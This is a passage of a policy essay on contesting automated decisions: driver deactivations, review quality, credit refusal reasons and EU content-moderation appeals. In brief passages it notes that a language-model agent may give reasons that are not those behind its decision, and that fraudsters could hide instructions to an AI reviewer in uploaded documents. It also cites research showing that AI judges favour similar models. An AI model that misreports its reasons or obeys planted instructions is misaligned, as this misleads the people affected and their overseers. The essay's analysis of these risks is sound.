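Other platforms have the same weakness. Fairwork (2026), a project that rates working conditions on platforms, found that three of the seven it examined in Poland could show an effective way for workers to appeal deactivations and other penalties. It found no evidence that workers at Bolt, Uber, Uber Eats or Wolt could reach a human within a reasonable time. These four may have had better procedures than they could document, but that would not help deactivated workers who couldn't find them.

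### Decisions too small to review one by one

A deactivation is a single event that an employee can examine, but Uber's software also sets the price of every ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. In 2021 the district court thought the drivers had not shown that ride matching affected them significantly. The appeal court looked at pricing as a whole and concluded that it did affect drivers significantly, because each fare has a financial consequence and fares together determine what a driver can earn.

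The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* reports on a claim filed in Amsterdam. The foundation behind the claim argues in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* that both pay-setting and ride allocation breach Article 22. It cites a preliminary estimate, which it commissioned from the consultancy Oxera, that 48 per cent of the Dutch drivers in the data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. No court has tested the estimate, and the average loss covers only those drivers, not drivers as a whole.

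No employee could usefully approve each fare before the app offers it. If pricing is unfair, a driver needs someone to review the pricing rule, much as Robodebt recipients needed a single ruling for everyone on income averaging.

### Evidence that a review was real

The appeal court's criticisms of Uber suggest that a company should be able to show how long its reviewers spent, what information they saw, what contact they had with the driver, whether they could overrule the software, and how often they did. A company can do well on any one of these and still rubber-stamp its software's decisions.

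Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. A reviewer who closes 200 cases in an eight-hour shift spends an average of 2.4 minutes on each. That may be enough to confirm that two accounts used the same stolen card, but it is too little to judge a month of disputed detours. The figure is useful only when compared with the time a careful person needs for the same kind of file. Reviewers who know that managers track it can also inflate it by leaving a file open while they do something else.

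A log of the records a reviewer opened shows more, though she may not have read them. A larger problem is that she may see only the data the software used. In Abdalla's case, a reviewer who saw only the two sign-in attempts would probably agree with the software, however long she spent on them. She would need his explanation and perhaps his phone's location. Organisations can also have reviewers write down a provisional view before they see the software's score, so that others can later tell whether the score changed their minds.

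The appeal court gave great weight to the interview with the fourth driver, but an employee can also interview a driver after a manager has already decided the case. The record should show that the driver knew the accusation before the interview, what he answered, and whether the reviewer checked his answer. Records from many cases should also show that some drivers' answers changed the outcome.

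Authority to overrule is harder to verify because working conditions can stop a reviewer from using the authority in her job description. She may need a supervisor's signature to restore an account but not to close one, or she may lose a bonus if her decisions slow the team down. This is why the pay and performance reviews of UnitedHealth's staff matter in the nH Predict lawsuit. Even a reviewer who can restore an account may be unable to change the faulty rule that keeps flagging honest drivers.

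The rate of overruling looks like the most direct test, but it depends on the software as well as on the reviewers:

o = e × c + (1 − e) × f

where o is the share of flags that reviewers overrule, e is the share of flags that are wrong, c is the share of wrong flags that reviewers correct, and f is the share of correct flags that they mistakenly overrule.

Suppose two platforms each flag 1,000 drivers, and reviewers on each correctly overrule 10 of the flags. On the first platform, 50 flags were wrong, so reviewers corrected a fifth of the errors and 40 innocent drivers lost their accounts. On the second, 10 flags were wrong and reviewers corrected them all. Both platforms report an overruling rate of 1 per cent. A high rate is also ambiguous, because it could come from careful reviewers correcting bad software or from careless reviewers clearing fraudsters.

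The organisation can measure c directly by mixing old cases with known answers into the queue. If it adds 100 flags that later evidence disproved and reviewers clear 20, c is about 20 per cent. It must also add correct flags, or a reviewer who clears everyone will get a perfect score. But reviewers may recognise the test cases, and errors that have already been exposed may be easier to spot than those nobody has found. Independently re-examining a random sample of confirmed deactivations would help with the second problem.

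The formula also applies to Uber's rule that two employees must agree. If each reviewer independently corrects 20 per cent of wrong flags and either can block a closure, together they correct 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent. If the second reviewer sees the first's conclusion, or both read the same incomplete file, they may correct little more than 20 per cent.

### Do people correct software or defer to it?

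Experiments suggest that c can be low even among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had made wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

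The radiologists were taking part in an experiment, so no patient depended on their answers. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help them choose which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. Staff could see the caller's allegations and other records, which may explain why they did better than a reviewer who sees little beyond a fraud signal.

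People may defer to recommendations whether or not a machine produces them. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports Dutch experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm. This is only mildly reassuring for a driver, because Uber's second employee could defer to the first as readily as to the software.

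Adding a person can make decisions less accurate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Organisations should therefore assign reviewers to questions they can judge better than the AI, such as whether a driver's explanation is believable, and not ask them to recalculate a score.

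### A human reviewer or a second AI

If employees often miss errors, a separate AI system might make a better reviewer. It can read the whole trip history in seconds and does not get tired. Suppose a platform suspends 100,000 drivers a year, a human review costs €15 and an AI review costs 10 cents. Reviewing every case would cost €1.5 million with people and €10,000 with AI. At that price, the AI could check every suspension, including those that nobody appeals.

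A second system helps only if it catches the first one's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested more than 350 models and found that their mistakes overlap substantially. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A second system from another vendor may therefore be less independent than it appears.

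Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related problem: models judging other models' work gave higher scores to those that resembled them. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as their abilities grew. Neither study tested appeals against account closures, so they give reason to test an AI reviewer before relying on it but don't prove that a human would do better. The organisation can give the AI and human reviewers the same cases with known answers and compare their c and f.

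The choice between a human and an AI reviewer depends on more than accuracy. A human reviewer can phone the driver, accept evidence that no designer anticipated and take responsibility for the result. An AI reviewer can also read a driver's statement, but a fraudster may learn to write statements that produce a favourable decision, or hide instructions to the AI in an uploaded document. Where Article 22 gives a driver the right to human intervention, review by a second machine does not satisfy it.

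AI and human reviewers can share the work. An AI reviewer could check every suspension and restore the account, within limits, when it finds a clear error. A person would decide before any permanent closure and whenever a driver disputes a suspension. This uses AI where it costs least and limits the harm from its mistakes, since a driver whom the AI fails to clear still reaches a person. If the AI wrongly reinstates fraudsters, the platform bears the cost, which it can measure and use to adjust the limits.

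### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which such decisions are lawful. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. Uber could then more easily argue that its contract with drivers justifies automated suspensions, but it would still have to offer human intervention and a way to contest them.

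Supporters can argue that this makes the law clearer and accepts that companies must automate decisions they make in large numbers. But more people would lose their income before dealing with a human. The Commission cannot change the law without the European Parliament and the member states' governments, and in October 2026 Rijo's explainer still described the existing article as in force. The UK has already replaced its own version with more permissive rules.

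A newer EU law, the Platform Work Directive, also protects platform workers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. Its reviewers must have the competence and authority to override the software, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

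## How lenders compute reasons for refusing credit

The Platform Work Directive requires written reasons, but a platform still has to work out which facts led its software to a decision. American lenders have faced this problem since the 1970s, when Congress first required them to tell applicants why they were refused. A lender that scores applications with points has to derive a few reasons from the total, and different methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

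### What American lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that her score was too low or that she did not meet its internal standards.

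The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B and publishes an official commentary on it. The commentary's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant wouldn't understand how it relates to repayment. An agent built on a language model could easily break the accuracy requirement, since the reasons it writes may not be the ones that produced its decision. If a scoring system and an employee both assess an application, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. They must come from both stages if the applicant's score was borderline and the employee then refused credit.

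The commentary calls for much less detail than Idaho's home-care participants needed. It states that listing more than four reasons probably won't help the applicant, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant who has lived in the same flat for nine years can't tell from those words whether the lender mistakenly thinks she moved in recently.

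To find out, she may have to use another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Lenders get much of their information from credit bureaus, companies that collect people's borrowing records. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a lender must identify the company whose report contributed to a refusal. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of her file, and she can dispute anything in it. The bureau must normally investigate within 30 days and correct or delete whatever it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. But PYMNTS points out that her rights depend on how the lender obtained a record. A rent history from a bureau may therefore come with different protections than the same history from another source.

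Neither law gives her the right to appeal the lender's decision. If the bureau corrects her file, the lender doesn't have to reopen her application, so she may have to apply again.

### The rules in late 2026

Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, although the CFPB has withdrawn much of its guidance on this duty. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they must give specific, accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In a later circular, published in the Federal Register, the CFPB (2024) added that lenders using AI could not tick a reason on the official sample form if it did not fit the case. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. It also withdrew a circular on how thoroughly companies must investigate disputes about credit files.

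The regulation and its commentary still require lenders to give accurate reasons, but the regulator has withdrawn its explicit warning about models that lenders can't explain. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new "Circular 2026-03" on AI refusals, but the description closely matches the withdrawn 2022 circular and may be a mistaken reference to it.

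In April 2026 the CFPB made it harder to challenge a scoring rule as a whole. It removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Act does not cover disparate impact, according to its *Regulations and policy* page. Disparate impact means that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not the lender intended it. The change took effect on 21 July. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations ask a federal court to overturn it. Individual notices can't replace challenges to a whole scoring rule, because the reasons in one applicant's letter don't show whether a scorecard rejects one group more often than another.

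In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' AI. The campaign group Better Markets objects that the framework fails to address the risk that lenders using AI will refuse creditworthy people without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI.

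### One scorecard, two main reasons

Suppose a lender's scorecard has two factors and a pass mark of 60 points. An applicant gets 20 of 80 points for card use because she has borrowed most of her credit card limit, and 10 of 50 for account age because her accounts are recent. Her total is 30, so she fails. The average applicant gets 45 for card use and 40 for account age, while those who only just pass get 40 and 22 on average.

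The main reason for her refusal depends on what the lender compares her points with:

| Lender measures from | Shortfall on card use | Shortfall on account age | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum points | 80 − 20 = 60 | 50 − 10 = 40 | Card use |
| Average of all applicants | 45 − 20 = 25 | 40 − 10 = 30 | Account age |
| Average of those who just passed | 40 − 20 = 20 | 22 − 10 = 12 | Card use |

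Measuring from the maximum favours factors that carry a lot of points. The average applicant falls 35 points short of the maximum on card use and only 10 short on account age, so the lender would give card use as the main reason to many people. Measuring from an average shows where this applicant differs from others.

The official commentary lists both of the averages in the table as acceptable, but not distance from the maximum. A lender may use an unlisted method only if its results are substantially similar to those of a listed one, so a lender that measures from the maximum would have to show this similarity across its applicants. In this example, measuring from the maximum gives a different main reason than the all-applicant average does. The two accepted averages also give different main reasons, so the lender can follow the rules and still choose which one the applicant gets.

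With two factors, the lender could disclose both. If a scorecard has a dozen factors and the lender gives four reasons, it leaves out the other eight. The lender's method of choosing reasons may then determine whether the applicant hears about account age, and so whether she thinks to check the opening dates in her credit file.

### Shapley values

A scorecard adds up points, but in a machine-learning model the effect of one factor often depends on the others. Shapley values are a common way to divide a model's output among its factors. The economist Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953 to split a joint payoff fairly among the people who produced it.

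The lender starts with a reference applicant, swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time, and records how far the score moves at each step. It does this in every possible order and averages the results. For card use in a model with two factors, the Shapley value is

φ(card) = ½ [v(card) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(age)]

where v is the score when the factors in brackets have the real applicant's values and the rest have the reference values.

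If the reference is the average applicant, the score starts at 45 + 40 = 85. Swapping in her card use lowers it by 25, and swapping in her account age lowers it by 30, whichever is swapped first. The values are therefore −25 and −30, the same as the distances from the average in the table. They add up to −55, the difference between the average applicant's score of 85 and her score of 30.

Now suppose a newer model takes off another 10 points when someone has both heavy card use and new accounts. If the lender swaps in card use first, the score falls by 25 for card use and then by 40 for account age. In the other order, it falls by 30 for account age and then by 35 for card use. The averages are −30 for card use and −35 for account age. The method splits the 10-point penalty equally between the two factors, and the applicant won't learn that the combination lowered her score.

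Shapley values also depend on the reference. If the lender used applicants who just passed as the reference, card use would again come out as the main reason. According to a footnote in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), a variant called counterfactual Shapley values has a further problem because it relies heavily on the model's predictions for people very unlike the applicant, where the model may behave differently. No version of the method can show whether the account dates in her file are right.

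### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's data that would have led to approval. Under the original scorecard, she needs 30 more points, which she could get by raising her card use score from 20 to 50, raising her account age score from 10 to 40, or raising each by 15. If borrowing under a third of her card limit earns 50 points, the lender might write, "We would have approved you if you had used less than a third of your limit."

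A statement of what change would have led to approval is easier to understand than a list of Shapley values, and the lender can produce it without revealing the model. But it leaves out the other routes to approval. Software usually searches for the smallest change that reverses the result, and someone has to decide whether a $2,000 lower card balance is a smaller change than two more years of account history. A lender that wants to be helpful will suggest paying down the card because nobody can make an account older overnight. The applicant may then never hear about account age, which is the main reason for the refusal when the lender compares her with the average applicant.

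### Why advice is not evidence

The suggestion to pay down the card is recourse, so it doesn't help an applicant who thinks the lender should have approved her the first time. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked, and finds counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. If the lender has recorded someone else's card debt as hers, following the advice to use less than a third of her limit would mean repaying money she never borrowed.

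An explanation that conflicts with common sense can reveal an error in the lender's model. For example, it might imply that the applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. Freiesleben and colleagues analysed such conflicts for three popular kinds of explanation. They proved that even when common sense is correct, a conflict shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's case. Most models make errors somewhere, and the decision about her may still be right.

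The proof concerns what should overturn a decision, which is a higher standard than what should prompt someone to look at it again. An explanation that makes no sense is a perfectly good reason to ask for a review, and the paper accepts that it can be a starting point. To win the review, the applicant needs something stronger. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence, which appear below with an unsuitable comparison:

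- **False data.** The bureau has mixed up her file with that of someone who has the same name. With the right records she gets 55 points for card use, which brings her total to 65, and she passes.
- **Evidence the lender overlooked.** Her accounts are new because she recently moved to the country. She has records of 12 years of loan repayments abroad, which the scorecard has no way to count.
- **An unsuitable comparison.** The lender scored her with a model built from borrowers with long domestic histories, although it has a separate model for newcomers, or has never tested whether its model works for them.
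- **High model uncertainty.** Other models that fit the lender's data equally well would have approved her.

An applicant can most easily prove that the data was false, provided she can see what the lender used. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to enter corrected values and see the result, since an error matters only if fixing it changes the decision. Evidence the lender overlooked is harder to assess. The scorecard assigns no points to foreign loans, so she has to persuade an employee that they are evidence that she is likely to repay.

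Model uncertainty arises because a lender makes some arbitrary choices when it trains a model, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different decisions for particular people. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. At least 40 of the models are wrong, whichever decision is right. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore treat the smaller share, here 40%, as a minimum estimate of the chance that a model trained this way misjudges her, assuming that her data are correct and the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

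The disagreement between the models shows that the lender's choice of model largely determined her result. This is a strong reason to have a person examine her case but a weak reason to approve her automatically. It doesn't mean that her refusal has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, because if refusing her was the right decision, the 40 models that approved her are mistaken.

Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that these measures cost money and may expose proprietary information. A lender would have to train extra models and check each for fairness, though it could reuse those models for every applicant until it next updated its system. It would be much cheaper to show applicants their data and accept documents from them, which would help with the errors they are best placed to spot.

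### SCHUFA and the company behind the score

Many lenders buy scores from other companies, which makes it harder to tell who owes the applicant an explanation. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders scores predicting how likely someone is to repay. It had supplied negative information about a person the judgment calls OQ, and a lender then refused OQ a loan.

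OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held and demanded that it erase entries OQ thought were false. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal which data it used and how it weighted them, claiming trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information, and that lenders made the decisions. UnitedHealth's subsidiary makes a similar argument about nH Predict. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ sued the authority in a Wiesbaden court, which referred the case to the EU Court.

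The EU Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan cases. The EU Court was worried that applicants would be left unprotected if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. They would have to ask the lender how the score worked, which the lender usually wouldn't know, and SCHUFA, which would know, wouldn't have to tell them.

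Under the ruling, a score that a loan officer weighs against plenty of other evidence may not count as a decision. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to determine whether German law validly authorised this kind of scoring, and it did not rule on SCHUFA's claim of trade secrecy. Even so, a company that sells fraud scores to other firms' agents can't assume that only those firms owe people an explanation.

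### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and trade secrets

The Court considered the trade secrets question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how the assessment worked, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide meaningful information about its logic. The company challenged the order, again citing trade secrets.

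An Austrian court found that the company had breached the GDPR by neither giving CK enough information nor adequately explaining why it couldn't. CK asked the Vienna city administration to enforce the ruling, but it refused because it thought the company had already done enough, so she went back to court. Years after being refused a €10 contract, she was still trying to find out why, which shows that a right to information is of little use if a company can exhaust the person who uses it.

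The EU Court held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to produce her credit profile. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by telling the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

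That suggestion is essentially a counterfactual explanation, which Huang and Grote, like Freiesleben and colleagues, consider a weak basis for contesting a decision. But the GDPR also entitles people to a copy of their personal data. CK could use both, for example by finding a false debt in her data and using the explanation to show that it affected the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may also entitle people to test alternative inputs or learn how much equally good models disagree, but neither ruling establishes this.

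The Court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The company can't refuse disclosure just by calling something secret, and national law can't generally exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Private inspection by an authority protects a valuable formula from competitors while letting someone outside the company check its claim of secrecy. But the authority doesn't know the applicant's circumstances, so an official may see that the model penalises recent accounts without realising that her file gives the wrong opening date. The applicant should therefore get her own data and the reasons in every case, with private inspection reserved for the formula and weights. An authority with few technical staff may also take months to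 examine a model, which is too long for someone who needs a phone or a flat.

### Do reasons help people game the score?

Lenders' more practical objection to disclosing reasons is that applicants can use them to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Someone who learns that her card balance lowered her score can move the debt to a relative's card just before she applies again. Someone who learns that her accounts are too new can ask a relative to add her to an old card account, which may lengthen her credit history on paper. If many people do this, the factors stop predicting repayment, and the lender may have to refuse or overcharge honest applicants.

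But many changes that raise a score also reduce the lender's risk. An applicant who pays off her credit card owes less and has more money each month to repay a new loan, so a lender should want her to know that paying it off would help. The ordinary factors are also largely public. FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, publishes approximate weights of 30 per cent for amounts owed and 15 per cent for the length of a person's credit history.

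A lender can also measure the harm done when applicants game its stated reasons. Suppose 1,000 refused applicants learn that account age counts, and 100 of them get approved after joining a relative's old account. If 15 of the 100 default, compared with 5 of every 100 other borrowers with the same score, gaming has caused about 10 extra defaults. The lender could stop counting accounts that belong to someone else and still give its reasons to the other 900.

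Unlimited testing poses a bigger fraud risk than a letter with four reasons. If anyone could test thousands of invented applications, a fraudster could find the easiest lies that would get a loan. Huang and Grote propose limiting how many times people can test their own alternatives. A lender could also restrict tests to corrections that the applicant can document, such as a lower balance shown on a bank statement. This would give her what she needs to prove that the lender used false data but be of little use to someone looking for a convincing lie.

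## Appeals against content removal in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, and to hear complaints about the decision. American lenders, by contrast, must give reasons for refusing credit but don't have to hear an appeal. Under the DSA, users can also take the dispute to an independent body at the platform's expense. At one of these bodies, reviewers disagree with the platform in most of the cases they examine, but they often can't examine a case because the platform hasn't sent them the post.

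### One removed photo

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the case of a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes. Facebook removed one of the photos, although both nipples were blurred in line with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta.

Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform that removes a post must tell the user:

- what it has done and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long;
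- the facts it relied on, including whether it acted on someone's report;
- whether software found the post or made the decision;
- which law or term of service the post broke, and why;
- how to challenge the decision.

The statement must be as specific as reasonably possible so that the user can appeal effectively. Citing only "adult nudity" identifies the rule but gives the photographer little to answer. If the platform alleges a visible nipple, the photographer can point to the blur.

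Article 20 then gives the photographer at least six months to complain to Meta, free of charge. Software may remove a photo without human involvement, but qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the decision may not be fully automated. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule applies however little the decision affects the user. But a company can involve its staff without giving them much influence, as Uber's drivers found. The DSA requires Meta to handle complaints in a timely way but sets no fixed deadline. If the complaint shows that the photo broke no rule, Meta must restore it.

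Under Article 21, the photographer can take the dispute to an outside body. Users may choose any body certified for their type of dispute, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. National regulators certify these bodies. *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists conditions for certification that include expertise and independence, financial and otherwise, from both platforms and users. Users don't have to complain to the platform first, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. Small firms are exempt from the scheme.

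The photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, in December 2025. Its reviewers looked at the photo, disagreed with Meta, and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026. The Centre charged the photographer nothing, and a user who loses doesn't normally have to pay the platform's costs either. Meta could have ignored the recommendation because these bodies' decisions aren't binding. Only a court could have forced it to restore the photo.

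The Centre decides whether a platform followed its own policies, interpreted with reference to human rights. This covers most disputes, since platforms made 99 per cent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms rather than to remove content reported as illegal, according to Stieffatre of the news agency Agence Europe. The Centre can correct a factual mistake or a misreading of the rule, but it can do much less for a photographer who thinks Meta shouldn't require blurring at all.

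### How informative the statements are

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, and X's records were the worst. Kaushal and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, studied 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database's design gives platforms a lot of discretion over what they reveal.

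Both audits cover the database's first months, and platforms may have improved since. Database entries also consist largely of standard categories, so the message a user receives may be fuller than the public entry. The audits are therefore better evidence of what researchers and regulators can learn than of what the photographer was told.

Platforms make millions of decisions a day, so software has to write nearly all the statements of reasons. An AI agent could describe what it detected in a particular photo as easily as it could name a category. But as with the reasons lenders give, the description is useful only if it matches the agent's actual reason for acting.

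### Complaints to the platform

Europeans used the DSA to challenge 50 million "abusive" platform decisions in two years, according to the headline of Stieffatre's article. The outside bodies examined just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned 52 per cent of the decisions. Nearly everyone who appeals therefore depends on the platform's own complaints system.

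In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta's appeals system did not let Facebook and Instagram users explain why they disagreed or attach evidence. Meta has since promised to give users who challenge a removal or demotion a text box and let them attach up to three files, as The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports. Users who want to report illegal content will reach the form in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Meta will also drop wording that the Commission called emotionally manipulative, such as suggestions that people consult a lawyer before filing a report.

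The European Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta avoided a possible fine as a result. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial because they leave problems such as unjustified account suspensions unsolved.

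Without a text box, the photographer can ask Meta to look again but can't point out the blur, so a reviewer who missed it the first time may miss it again. Even the welfare recipients in *Goldberg* could send a written statement.

### Winning by default

Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes outside the platform, received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026. About 12,400 were within its scope and contained enough information. If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favor without reviewing it.

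| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions after review | Platform overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left reported content up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 12,400 | 2,907 | 59% |

By the end of March the Centre had made 10,285 decisions and ruled for the user in 88 per cent of them. But 7,378 of the rulings for users were defaults, made without a review of the content. A reviewer looked at the content and disagreed with the platform in only 1,714 cases, or one in six of all decisions.

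Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) shows that more than three-quarters of the Centre's early decisions went against platforms. About two-thirds of those were defaults, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. A default shows that a platform didn't cooperate, but it isn't evidence that the platform made the wrong decision.

The Centre can often review a post that is still online by following the user's link, but once a platform removes a post or suspends an account, only the platform may still have the evidence. People whose accounts are suspended lose their photos, contact with friends and sometimes their income, yet the Centre reviewed fewer than 3 per cent of eligible suspension disputes. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases.

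Platforms sometimes told the Centre they couldn't find the content, although the user had supplied all the details the platforms had agreed were necessary. In other cases they sent only the text of the user's profile, or argued that suspensions for repeatedly sharing content fell outside Article 21. A platform that can't find the post behind a suspension doesn't have a usable decision record, so its own staff would struggle to review the suspension too.

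YouTube's objection, privacy, was more serious, because a platform does have to protect the people who appear in a disputed post. In the first reporting period YouTube sent nothing, and the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. A spokesperson said that the Centre lacked the safeguards YouTube needed to share users' data, according to Black Belt News Network. The two sides later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first material. But privacy was evidently not the only obstacle, since Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) says that the Centre asked Google, YouTube's owner, for more than 850 items between October 2025 and September 2026 and received two.

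### Why the overturn rate rose

The Centre received 43,000 disputes in those 12 months, six of which overlap with the earlier year. More than 19,600 initially appeared eligible, and reviewers saw the content in nearly 5,000 decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). They overturned 74 per cent of those decisions, compared with 59 per cent in the previous report.

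It would be easy to blame the increase on scams, which the Centre began to cover only in December 2025. Reviewers found that platforms had wrongly left up reported scam content in 86 per cent of about 1,000 cases. If that accounts for about 860 of roughly 3,700 overturned decisions, the rate for everything else is

(3,700 − 860) ÷ (5,000 − 1,000) = 71 per cent

Scams therefore explain only a small part of the rise. The mix of other disputes may also have changed, since campaign groups submit some of them in large batches and choose cases they expect to win.

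As with Medicare refusals, these rates can't be applied to decisions that nobody disputed. The 35 per cent rate for suspensions is especially uncertain because it depends on which cases the platforms chose to document. If the platforms mostly sent the posts that looked worst, reviewers would have overturned a larger share of the suspensions they never saw.

### Rulings that platforms can ignore

A company that defaults in court is bound by the judgment, as Uber was in Abdifatah Abdalla's case, but a platform that defaults at the Centre can ignore the resulting letter in the user's favour. Platforms therefore have little reason to send the Centre the content. Every week the Centre hears from frustrated users who have won their cases but still can't get into their accounts.

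Platforms sometimes comply. TikTok restored the account of a Romanian user after the Centre found that the post behind the suspension wasn't hate speech. But the Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes that three civil society groups brought over content left online, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The platforms rejected the rest or never replied. Platforms don't consistently report what they do after a ruling, so nobody can calculate how often users benefit.

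Legislators made the rulings non-binding because experts feared that private bodies would otherwise replace courts. This concern justifies letting platforms disagree with a ruling, but not letting them fail to respond. The DSA already requires platforms to engage with the bodies in good faith. Regulators could interpret this as requiring platforms to send the disputed content, say whether they will follow each ruling, and explain any refusal. For ordinary accounts, a platform could also agree to restore access if it loses a case by default, unless it produces evidence of a serious danger.

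The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, identifies five problem areas: the exchange of case information, the implementation of rulings, eligibility, fees, and how platforms tell users that dispute bodies exist. The study concludes that the system works but needs clearer rules and better cooperation. Platforms, regulators and dispute bodies are now discussing common practices.

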